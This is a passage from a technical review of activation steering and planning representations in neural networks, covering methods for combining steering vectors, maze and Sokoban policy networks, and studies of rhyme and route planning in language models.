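Adding vectors changes both the length and the direction of an activation, while rotation changes only the direction. One approach rotates the activation for each trait in turn, using a separate plane for each, but Ghasemi and colleagues found that these rotations also interfere with each other. On a 10-point scale, the unsteered model scored 5.75 for "concise" and 7.50 for "expert". Rotating for "concise" and then "expert" gave 6.00 and 7.69, while the reverse order gave 5.75 and 7.31.

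The proposed method, ORBIT, combines the planes into one shared subspace. It turns the part of each activation inside this subspace towards a blend of the trait directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The blend gives more weight to traits that the activation currently opposes. If the activation opposes none of them, ORBIT doesn't change it.

ORBIT scored 6.38 and 7.69 for "concise" and "expert", a small gain for the pair with strongly opposed vectors. Across all pairs of personality traits in the same model, the average score rose from 1.76 without steering to 2.50 with addition and 4.03 with ORBIT. ORBIT's advantage was less consistent for tones. With three tones in Llama 3.1 8B, addition scored 5.74 and ORBIT 5.65.

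Most of ORBIT's improvement appeared only with its optional "boost", which adds vectors after the rotation. In a test on pairs of personality traits in Qwen2.5 7B, the trait score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with rotation and the boost. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but cut coherence from 82.2 to 56.6. ORBIT therefore has the same trade-off between trait score and coherence as addition, though at higher trait scores. It also takes more computation than adding a vector at one layer, because it acts at two points in every layer.

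In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) combined steering vectors for up to eight related traits by keeping only the part of each vector that lay within the main directions of the model's normal activations. They still had to search for a strength that preserved coherence.

### Learning how to combine

Another approach is to train the combination itself. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one input vector, or steering token, for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. They trained each token to reproduce the effect of a written instruction. They then froze these tokens and trained one more, meaning "and", on pairs of behaviours. The model stayed frozen throughout.

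The table shows the percentage of Qwen3 8B's answers that met every constraint. "Familiar" combinations contain only behaviours used to train the "and" token, while "new" ones contain at least one that was not. The token was never trained on three behaviours at once.

| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
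| Merged low-rank adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens with trained "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |

The trained "and" token evidently generalised, because it helped with behaviours and numbers of behaviours absent from its training. Using it with written instructions raised the score on new three-way combinations to 62.9%. On new pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, however, tokens scored 67.0%, slightly below the 67.8% for instructions alone. The method also needs a large training set, with 50,000 prompts sampled for each behaviour.

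The first row probably understates how well addition works. The few answers that met the constraints scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the steering had largely broken the model's output. Kang and colleagues found that language vectors work well on their own when applied at a suitable layer and strength, so poor settings may have caused some of this damage.

Radevski and colleagues also tested whether the order of the tokens mattered. Without "and", accuracy on a pair differed by an average of 25.3 points between the two orders. The trained "and" token reduced the difference to 5.3 points. This is an improvement for constraints such as "in Spanish" and "under 50 words", which mean the same in either order. But swapping two steps of a plan should change what the model does, and training on unordered pairs does not encourage the token to represent sequence.

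### Sequences

Adding vectors loses their order, which has not mattered so far because all the combinations were unordered. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) tested sequences in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They showed it six-panel comic strips and tried to change the order in which it read the panels.

They first built a mean-difference vector from prompts with and without the instruction to read the comic in reverse. Each panel carried a random letter, and the model had to name the letter on a given panel, for example the second. Adding the vector made the model count from the right instead of the left. When they added it across layers 20 to 28, 65% of the model's free descriptions also began with the last panel.

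Gandikota and Bau then repeated the procedure for all 720 possible orders of six panels. The vector for reverse order was 91.3% accurate, while the others reached only about 40%. The model could follow all 720 orders perfectly when a prompt stated the order, so the task was not too hard for it. They suggest that "reverse" is a single concept with its own direction, whereas the model follows an arbitrary order such as 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5 by looking back at the list in the prompt.

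This is some of the clearest evidence that a vector can select a familiar order but has trouble specifying a new one, though it covers only mean-difference vectors at a fixed strength. Vectors trained by gradient descent might do better, as they did for Yang and colleagues on single tasks.

Gandikota and Bau had more success with attention. Of 1,152 attention heads, they found 100 that attend to whichever panel the model is describing. Forcing these heads to attend to a chosen panel made the model's answer match that panel 83.1% of the time. When they switched the target every 50 tokens, the descriptions closely followed the scheduled order (rank correlation 0.87), and the model finished describing one panel before moving to the next. But the experimenters, rather than the model, set the sequence, and no panel's description depended on the success of an earlier step.

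### Conditions

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built if-then rules from two vectors. A condition vector c detects a type of prompt, and a behaviour vector v changes the response:

h' = h + f(h)·αv

Here f(h) is 1 if the activation is sufficiently aligned with c, and 0 otherwise. The model can therefore refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, which adding v on every prompt cannot achieve. The method can also combine conditions, as in "if the prompt is about hate speech or adult content, refuse". The threshold function f, rather than the behaviour vector, implements the "if" and the "or".

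A gate can also reverse the direction of steering. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses activations to detect whether an argument is logically valid, then makes α negative for valid arguments and positive for invalid ones. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

In both studies, the condition is a property of the text, such as its topic or validity. In a longer task, a condition may hold at some steps and not at others. An agent told to ask before changing shared files should start asking when it opens one and stop when it moves to a private file. Lee and Padhi's gate cannot do this as designed, because it adds the behaviour vector at every later step once the condition is met during generation. *GAPS* (2026) describes other gates that check the condition again at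 each generation step. These could switch off as well as on, if the model's activations show when the condition has changed.

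## Small networks trained to plan

When a steering vector fails to make a language model follow a plan, the cause is hard to identify because nobody knows exactly what plan the model had or where it was stored. Small networks trained to play a single game are easier to study. Researchers can see the whole game world, list every possible move, and in some cases read the plan from the network's activations before the network carries it out.

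### The cheese vector

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, steered a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves an agent through mazes. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The network seems to have learned two goals, so a steering vector could shift the balance between them.

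The network is convolutional, so it processes a picture of the maze as a grid and keeps that layout in its middle layers. The layer that Mini and colleagues steered has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. An activation near the top left of a channel mainly reflects what is near the top left of the maze.

The "cheese vector" is the network's activations on a maze with the cheese minus its activations on the same maze without the cheese, both computed with the agent at its starting square. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step greatly reduced the probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Adding the vector had no effect.

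Subtracting the vector often, but not always, had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. The vector therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular place, and adding it changes little when the network already detects cheese there. If the vector encoded a general drive to seek cheese, adding it should have strengthened that drive.

This also explains why a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. As a simplified example, suppose a corridor has five squares and a single channel is 1 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere. If the cheese is on the second square, the cheese vector is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting this vector in another corridor leaves only zeros if the cheese is also on the second square. If the cheese is on the fourth square, the result is (0, −1, 0, 1, 0), which still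 has the 1 that marks the cheese. The real network may tolerate small shifts because its 16 × 16 channels cover a 25 × 25 maze, so each activation spans more than one tile.

Averaging over many mazes, as the mean-difference recipe does, would not solve the problem. In the corridor, the average over all five positions is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Subtracting this average leaves 0.8 of the signal at the cheese. Subtracting five times as much removes the signal but puts −1 on each of the four empty squares.

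### A goal or a place

Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" by editing a maze so that a path reached the extreme top-right corner, then subtracting the network's activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. A vector made from one maze often drew the agent to the corner in other mazes too.

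The researchers suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. If so, this vector would be more like a goal vector than the cheese vector is. But the corner is in the same place in every maze of a given size, so a vector that only marked a place could transfer between them just as well. A better test would be a vector that made the agent go to the cheese wherever it was, which neither vector does.

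Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, and Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two did not interfere. But the effects are easy to reconcile, because ignoring the cheese removes the main goal competing with the corner, and neither effect has to happen first.

The researchers had more success steering the agent toward a new destination. Eleven of the 128 channels appeared to track the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. When they set a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5, the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze.

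Changing one activation could thus make the network follow a route of many steps around the maze's walls. The experimenter set the destination by choosing which of the channel's 256 activations to change, and the network found the route. The edit probably changed where the network detected cheese rather than its goal, so it would not work on a network that had never learned to seek cheese.

The edits also gave only partial control over the agent. For each target square, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean probability of the correct moves along the shortest path. This averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel, 0.695 when they edited all eleven, and more when they put real cheese on the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, though it could still recover from a wrong turn.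 Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach, so the goal learned in training still affected the agent's path.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban board

Finding a way through a maze requires little planning, since the agent can turn back after a mistake. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

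*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. It learned from rewards alone, without being given a planning algorithm or a model of the game.

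Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". Probes that used only the 32 numbers for that square did far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped little, which suggests that the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait a few steps before moving.

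To test whether these arrows affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken that first step. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the percentage of successes over 200 levels of each type, with vectors of similar length from untrained probes as a control.

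| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Control success rates for the agent's route were high and varied widely between probes, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes push the agent onto the long one. The box results at the third layer are more convincing because random vectors almost never succeeded there.

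Bush and colleagues also tried to improve the agent's play in another 200 levels, where it always blocked a corridor by pushing a box onto the nearest target too soon. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time to compute, but adding the right vectors at one or two squares let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Random disruption is less likely to explain this result, because the agent still had to make a good sequence of moves after the edit.

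### How strongly to intervene

These experiments added the probe's vector at a fixed strength. Bush and colleagues found that too little had no effect and too much disrupted the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, argue that fixed addition had been shown to work only on toy levels, and that hard levels require a strength that adapts to the activation. For a probe with weights p, they used

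h' = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This raises the probe's reading, h·p, to α if it is lower and leaves it unchanged otherwise. With α = 30, it adds 18 to a square's reading if that reading is 12, and 2 if it is 28. The researchers also set the readings for the competing directions to zero.

They had trained their own 1.29-million-parameter network of the same design and tested single moves on hard levels from a standard collection. A box moved in the requested direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures involved moves that would obviously have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more lenient measure.

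Comparing the two studies' percentages cannot settle the dispute, because one study counts whole levels and the other counts single moves. The studies also differ on whether the agent or a box is easier to redirect, likely in part because they edited different numbers of squares. Bush and colleagues blocked the whole short route, and when they left out this step, success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes'. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues edited only the square that the box or agent occupied. They suspect that the other squares still held contradictory information, which would weaken the edit at any strength.

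When the edits stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The edits had changed the route but not the goal of solving the level.

### Many small vectors in many places

Each part of a Sokoban plan is represented linearly, but no single direction represents the whole plan. To make a box go down twice and then right twice, an experimenter adds the "down" vector at two squares and the "right" vector at two others. To send the box right first, the experimenter adds the same two vectors at different squares. Steering a language model usually means adding the same vector at every token. Adding both Sokoban vectors at every square in this way would not specify either route.

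A single vector of 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers, the size of a layer, could hold all these edits, but it would fit only one arrangement of walls and boxes and would have to change as the agent carried out the plan. The short vectors can be reused. Five of them, one for each of the four directions and one for "never", can describe 5⁶⁴ different boards of box arrows, though very few of these are sensible plans.

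*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the network's storage was simpler than the probes had suggested. Of its 96 channels, 59 are "path channels" that mostly record future movements, and many of these represent a single direction. A high value in a "box right" channel at a given square means the network will push a box right from there. To test how much the channels matter, the researchers erased the values carried over from the previous step. Erasing them in the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing them in a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

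Direct edits to the channels redirected play more often than edits made through probes, by the same lenient measure as before. Edits to channels that track the agent succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For channels that track boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a small difference given the margins of error. The probe figures come from the 2024 study, which used hard levels, whereas the later study generally used medium ones, so the comparison may favour the channels. Even so, a plausible explanation is that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, which can happen when the direction a probe uses to read a feature differs from the one the network uses to store it.

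The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that hold only the next action. These edits control a single move but do not change the plan, so a high success rate on single moves is weak evidence of control over a longer goal.

The weights show how a few edits can change a whole route. With each computation, the network extends each path by about one square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so that an alternative can replace it. Adding "never" to the short route may work similarly. The network therefore does most of the replanning, and the experimenter only has to mark the right squares.

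The network also stores the order of moves. A path usually makes the order clear because each square leads to the next, but two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. In that case, a long-term channel holds the later move while a short-term channel holds the earlier one. After the first box has moved, the later move passes into its own short-term channel. The channel holding each move therefore indicates its order, much as the matrices A and B did in the earlier example of binding.

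### Vectors trained to add up

The maze and Sokoban researchers looked for vectors in networks that were already trained. *Plan Arithmetic* instead trained a network so that adding the vectors for two tasks would give the vector for doing both.

The network's encoder turns the first and last images of a demonstration into a plan vector v, and the agent's first and current images into a vector u for its progress so far. A second part of the network chooses the next action from the current image and the difference v − u. For example, if chopping a tree is (1, 0) and making bread is (0, 1), then chopping two trees and making bread is (2, 1). The difference is (1, 1) after the agent has chopped one tree and (0, 0) when it has finished everything, whereas a constant steering vector would stay at (2, 1).

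The network learned by imitating expert demonstrations, without labels for the individual skills. One additional training objective required the vectors for two parts of a demonstration to add up to the vector for the whole, and another brought the vectors for different demonstrations of the same task closer together.

The main test used a simple crafting game with five skills, such as breaking rocks and building houses. Training tasks contained at most four skills. The first three columns of the table give the agent's success rate when it followed one demonstration containing 4, 8 or 16 skills. The last three give its success rate when it followed the sum of the vectors for two demonstrations, so "2 + 2" means two demonstrations with two skills each.

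| Version | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73 | 40 | 28 | 76 | 64 | 30 |
| No training for addition | 68 | 44 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No subtraction of progress | 61 | 28 | 13 | 60 | 47 | 23 |

When trained without the objective that made the plan vectors for a task's parts add up to the vector for the whole, the network still followed long demonstrations about as well, but it almost always failed when given a sum of plan vectors. A network can evidently have useful plan vectors that do not combine by addition. With the full method, the success rate was about ten percentage points lower with a sum than with a single demonstration of the same total length.

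Success fell steeply on longer tasks, but ordinary mistakes adding up could explain much of the drop. If the agent completes four skills 73% of the time and every group of four is equally hard, it should complete eight 53% of the time and 16 about 28% of the time. The measured rates were 40% and 28%. The vectors seem to have stayed usable on tasks much longer than those in training, even though the agent often failed to finish.

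The encoder receives only the first and last images of a demonstration, so it discards the order of the tasks even before anyone adds two vectors. Two demonstrations with the same start and end get the same vector. The agent therefore has to infer the order from the scene. If the task is to take a red cube out of a box and put a yellow one in, the agent can learn that the box must be empty first. This would also work for fetching a key and opening a locked door, but not for visiting two open rooms in a requested order. The crafting test did not measure whether the agent got the order right, because it counted a run as successful if the agent used the right skills on the right types of objects.

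### What carries over to language models

The Sokoban results weaken one argument against linear steering, because a language model's plan that a single vector cannot redirect may still consist of linear parts that the vector did not change. Editing several tokens or layers with different vectors would test this possibility better than searching for one stronger vector.

Finding the right places to intervene would be much harder in a language model, though. In a convolutional network, each group of activations corresponds to a square on the board, so an experimenter knows which activations to edit to change the plan at that square. A language model has a residual stream for each token, but no part of it is known in advance to hold the third step of a plan, and steps the model has not yet written have no tokens of their own.

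The narrow training of these networks also made them easier to steer. Every Sokoban level had the same aim, and four directions of movement were enough to describe any route. Both of the maze network's destinations appeared in its training, and none of the experiments gave a trained network an entirely new kind of goal. An 8-billion-parameter language model is about 6,000 times as large as the Sokoban network of Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues and has to represent many more kinds of action. Its usual training does not require the vectors for two tasks to sum to the vector for doing both, so the success of *Plan Arithmetic* gives little reason to expect that they will.

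Some of the difficulties may be specific to small networks that process images. The cheese vector failed to transfer between mazes because it was tied to a position in the picture. A language model starts with the same token vector for "cheese" wherever the word appears, so a steering vector for an object could transfer more easily between texts.

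## Plans inside language models

Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for plans in a language model because it is clear after the first line where the second has to rhyme. A model could choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the second line, or choose it before starting the line and write towards it. Either strategy can produce a good couplet, so researchers have to examine the activations to find out which one a model uses.

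### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They studied its activations with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates the layers' computation using a few active features at a time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well, so the line still made sense.

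The researchers then suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. The edit affected the final word only when they made it at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that the researchers did not report a steering strength and found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

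An edit at one token thus changed a whole line, and the model generated the other words without further edits. But the planned item was a single word about six tokens ahead. Most later experiments have also tested for one word, or for a rhyme family (a set of words that rhyme), a few tokens ahead. Planning a single word or rhyme family is much simpler than planning an ordered list of steps.

### Telling planning from improvising

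*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) proposed two criteria for deciding whether a model plans a later word. The first, future-token encoding, requires an earlier feature to encode that word, meaning that the word ranks near the top when the feature's direction is multiplied by the model's output matrix. The second, precursor influence, requires that subtracting the feature changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

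A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes the word but has an effect only immediately before the model writes that word counts as improvisation. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the word already appears in the prompt or if the edit produces nonsense.

By these criteria, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improvised when given the carrot line. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. In short Python programs, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. One program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. As the model wrote the comma after the name of the list, a feature for the later "1" was already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program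 failed its test.

Some of these cases may not involve plans. In a program for tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature for the "2" in n(n+1)(n+2)/6 was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. Only one layer of attention has run by then, so the model is unlikely to have selected a formula. Suppressing such an early feature may disrupt the program without removing a plan.

The criteria also require the words before the planned one to change, but don't require them to fit the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explicitly require this fit. In their definition, a representation of the planned word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of Austin might cause the last word, but it would not explain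 "is", which fits any capital. They add that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though this counting requires no planning.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a small test of backward planning because it depends on the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". When the answer needed "an", the 14-billion-parameter model produced it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always produced "a". Deleting the features for the coming noun made successful models worse at producing "an". Multiplying the same features by five improved the choice of article where a model had failed. Neither edit did much when the right article was "a", which the models tend to produce anyway.

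Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, by lying close to its output direction. When they changed these features while freezing all the others, the effect was much weaker, so the features must work largely through other features that prepare the article.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar effect with mean-difference vectors. They used pairs of answers that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and added the vector only at the question mark. This shifted both the answer and the article before it in all 23 models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

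Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is present from one billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen conclude that it emerges with scale. Their results are easier to reconcile than these conclusions because the two studies measured different things. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering changed how often a model wrote each grammatical article. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether an unsteered model chose the right one, and they also found planning features in models that usually chose the wrong one.

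### Which token carries the rhyme

Maar and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on couplets. They used 85 first lines per rhyme family to build a vector for changing one family into another, and added it at a single token with a strength of 1.5. Adding it at the last word of the first line steered every model, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

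*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a similar pattern from activation patching. For example, Ma and Rui took a first line that ended in "fright" and replaced one token's activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the new word when they replaced the token's activations at all layers at once. Each figure comes from 100 completions, but these cover only five pairs of lines.

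| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B showed that the last word lost most of its influence around layer 30, just as the newline gained influence. The newline's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. Steering vectors gave similar results, with success rates of 85–95% at the newline between layers 30 and 40.

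In the other models, the newline contained information that the models apparently did not use. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the newline. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline clearly outperformed one at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting words eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Yet patching the newline in Qwen or Llama barely affected the rhyme. The newline may contain information about the rhyme only because it attends to the previous word, and later tokens may get the rhyme directly from that word.

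Jacopin tested four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and also found the newline inactive. Patching it at every layer produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Injecting a feature for a particular word at the newline made that word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin chose features by the words they directly promote, which could have missed features for planned words, but the patching test does not depend on that choice. Jacopin describes the result as a limit on where the Anthropic finding applies, not a refutation.

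The same study weakens one argument that models plan. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, steering worked at only one position, usually the last token. But random features also had their strongest effect there, because the last token has the most direct path to the output. An effect concentrated at one token is therefore poor evidence of a plan unless that token comes well before the word it affects.

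### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Successful steering at the last word of the first line is also ambiguous evidence of planning. It may have much the same effect as replacing that word in the poem, and a model that improvised would rhyme with the replacement too. Steering at the words between that one and the rhyme is more informative.

In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether such lines lead up to their rhymes, they removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete the rest. If the model still tends to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light", the earlier words lead up to it. In every model, unsteered lines were completed with words from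 the original rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines were completed with words from the new rhyme family at a similar rate.

Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result with Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and amplified those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the steered words before the new rhyme did not make it more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and continued steering, the model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the steered one.

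Differences between the tests may explain much of this disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, and these strong cues could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both cues. They also used mean-difference vectors, while Hanna and Ameisen edited individual features and acknowledge that their search missed many of the features involved in rhyming.

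Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 finds the rhyme in a couplet. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the coming line break make the model attend to the end of the first line and copy its sound. The model therefore finds the rhyme late. Li and colleagues similarly found that representations of later tasks appeared just before the model needed them. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active a little earlier, as when a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features during children's stories sometimes made the model write a whole phrase to fit the word, and larger models did this more often.

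### The heads that carry the rhyme

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads. One of their couplets began with a line ending in "brick". Partway through the second line, the unsteered model preferred "every trick", while the steered model preferred "sun and rain". The difference in raw score between the first tokens of these phrases was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. When they left the model unsteered but gave the two heads their steered outputs, the difference was 4.61. The two heads therefore recovered

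(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. The other three couplets gave 59%, 66% and 93%.

Ma and Rui found a similar bottleneck in Gemma 3 27B. They ranked attention heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the newline's whole activation.

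The heads also help explain how a vector at one token can have its effect at the right time. In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads attended to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they contributed much to the next word only at certain positions, usually near the end. The prompt asked for a couplet and the model already had a procedure for writing one, so the vector only had to change the rhyme sound. This is easier than steering towards rhyme in general, which was among the least steerable traits in Subbiah and colleagues' study.

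### A map and a route in a grid world

A route is closer to what people usually mean by a plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for a route in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). The model saw a maze as text, with one token per square, then reasoned and chose a single move towards the goal. In a version with a key and a locked door, it reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it could carry out steps in order when the prompt explained the rules.

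Arghal and colleagues first trained probes to predict what was on each square of the map, using activations recorded at three chat-template tokens (standard markers between parts of a conversation) just before the model began to reason. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small non-linear probe 75.7%. The non-linear probe usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was worse at finding walls. The researchers conclude that the model stores the map non-linearly.

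The linear probe's low score is weak evidence for that conclusion because the probe's design made the task impossible. Its input was the activation and the coordinates of a square, and a linear probe can only add separate contributions from the two. Moving from one given square to another therefore changes the difference between its outputs for "goal" and "open" by the same amount in every grid.

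Suppose the goal is at square P and square Q is open in one grid, and the two are swapped in another. The probe must favor "goal" more strongly at P than at Q in the first grid, and less strongly in the second. No linear probe of this kind can do both, regardless of how the model stores the goal. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

To read the route from activations, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before reasoning. Activations from after reasoning were more informative about the first few moves but less informative about longer sequences.

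Random guessing would get all five moves right only 0.1% of the time, so it is a lenient baseline. A decoder that gets the first move right 41.5% of the time needs to get each of the next four right only about 65% of the time to get all five right 7.3% of the time. It could achieve some of that accuracy by predicting that the agent keeps going in the same direction, or by decoding roughly where the goal is. Larger decoders were not consistently better, which is some evidence that the decoder was not solving the maze itself.

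On the other hand, even a perfect probe might score badly. In an open grid, a goal three squares to the right and two up has ten shortest routes. The model chose one move at a time, so it may not have settled on any of the ten when the researchers recorded its activations.

The researchers also patched activations between pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the move in 456 runs, at any of the tokens they tried, including the chat-template tokens. Patching every layer at once did change the move, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Neither result isolates a plan, because replacing every layer at the grid tokens is much like showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer may only copy in a different answer.

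### Beliefs and actions

An agent may also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this in GPT-OSS-20B on one 9×9 grid with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate how likely the model thought each state was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each one. The belief–action gap is

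(expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

where both averages use the probe's estimate of the state.

Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is at square A and a 30% chance that it is at B. Going left is worth 4 at A and 0 at B, and going right is worth 2 at A and 3 at B. The expected value is 2.8 for left and 2.3 for right, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.5. An agent that goes left has no gap, even if it is at B, because the gap measures whether the action is consistent with the probe's probabilities, not whether it is correct.

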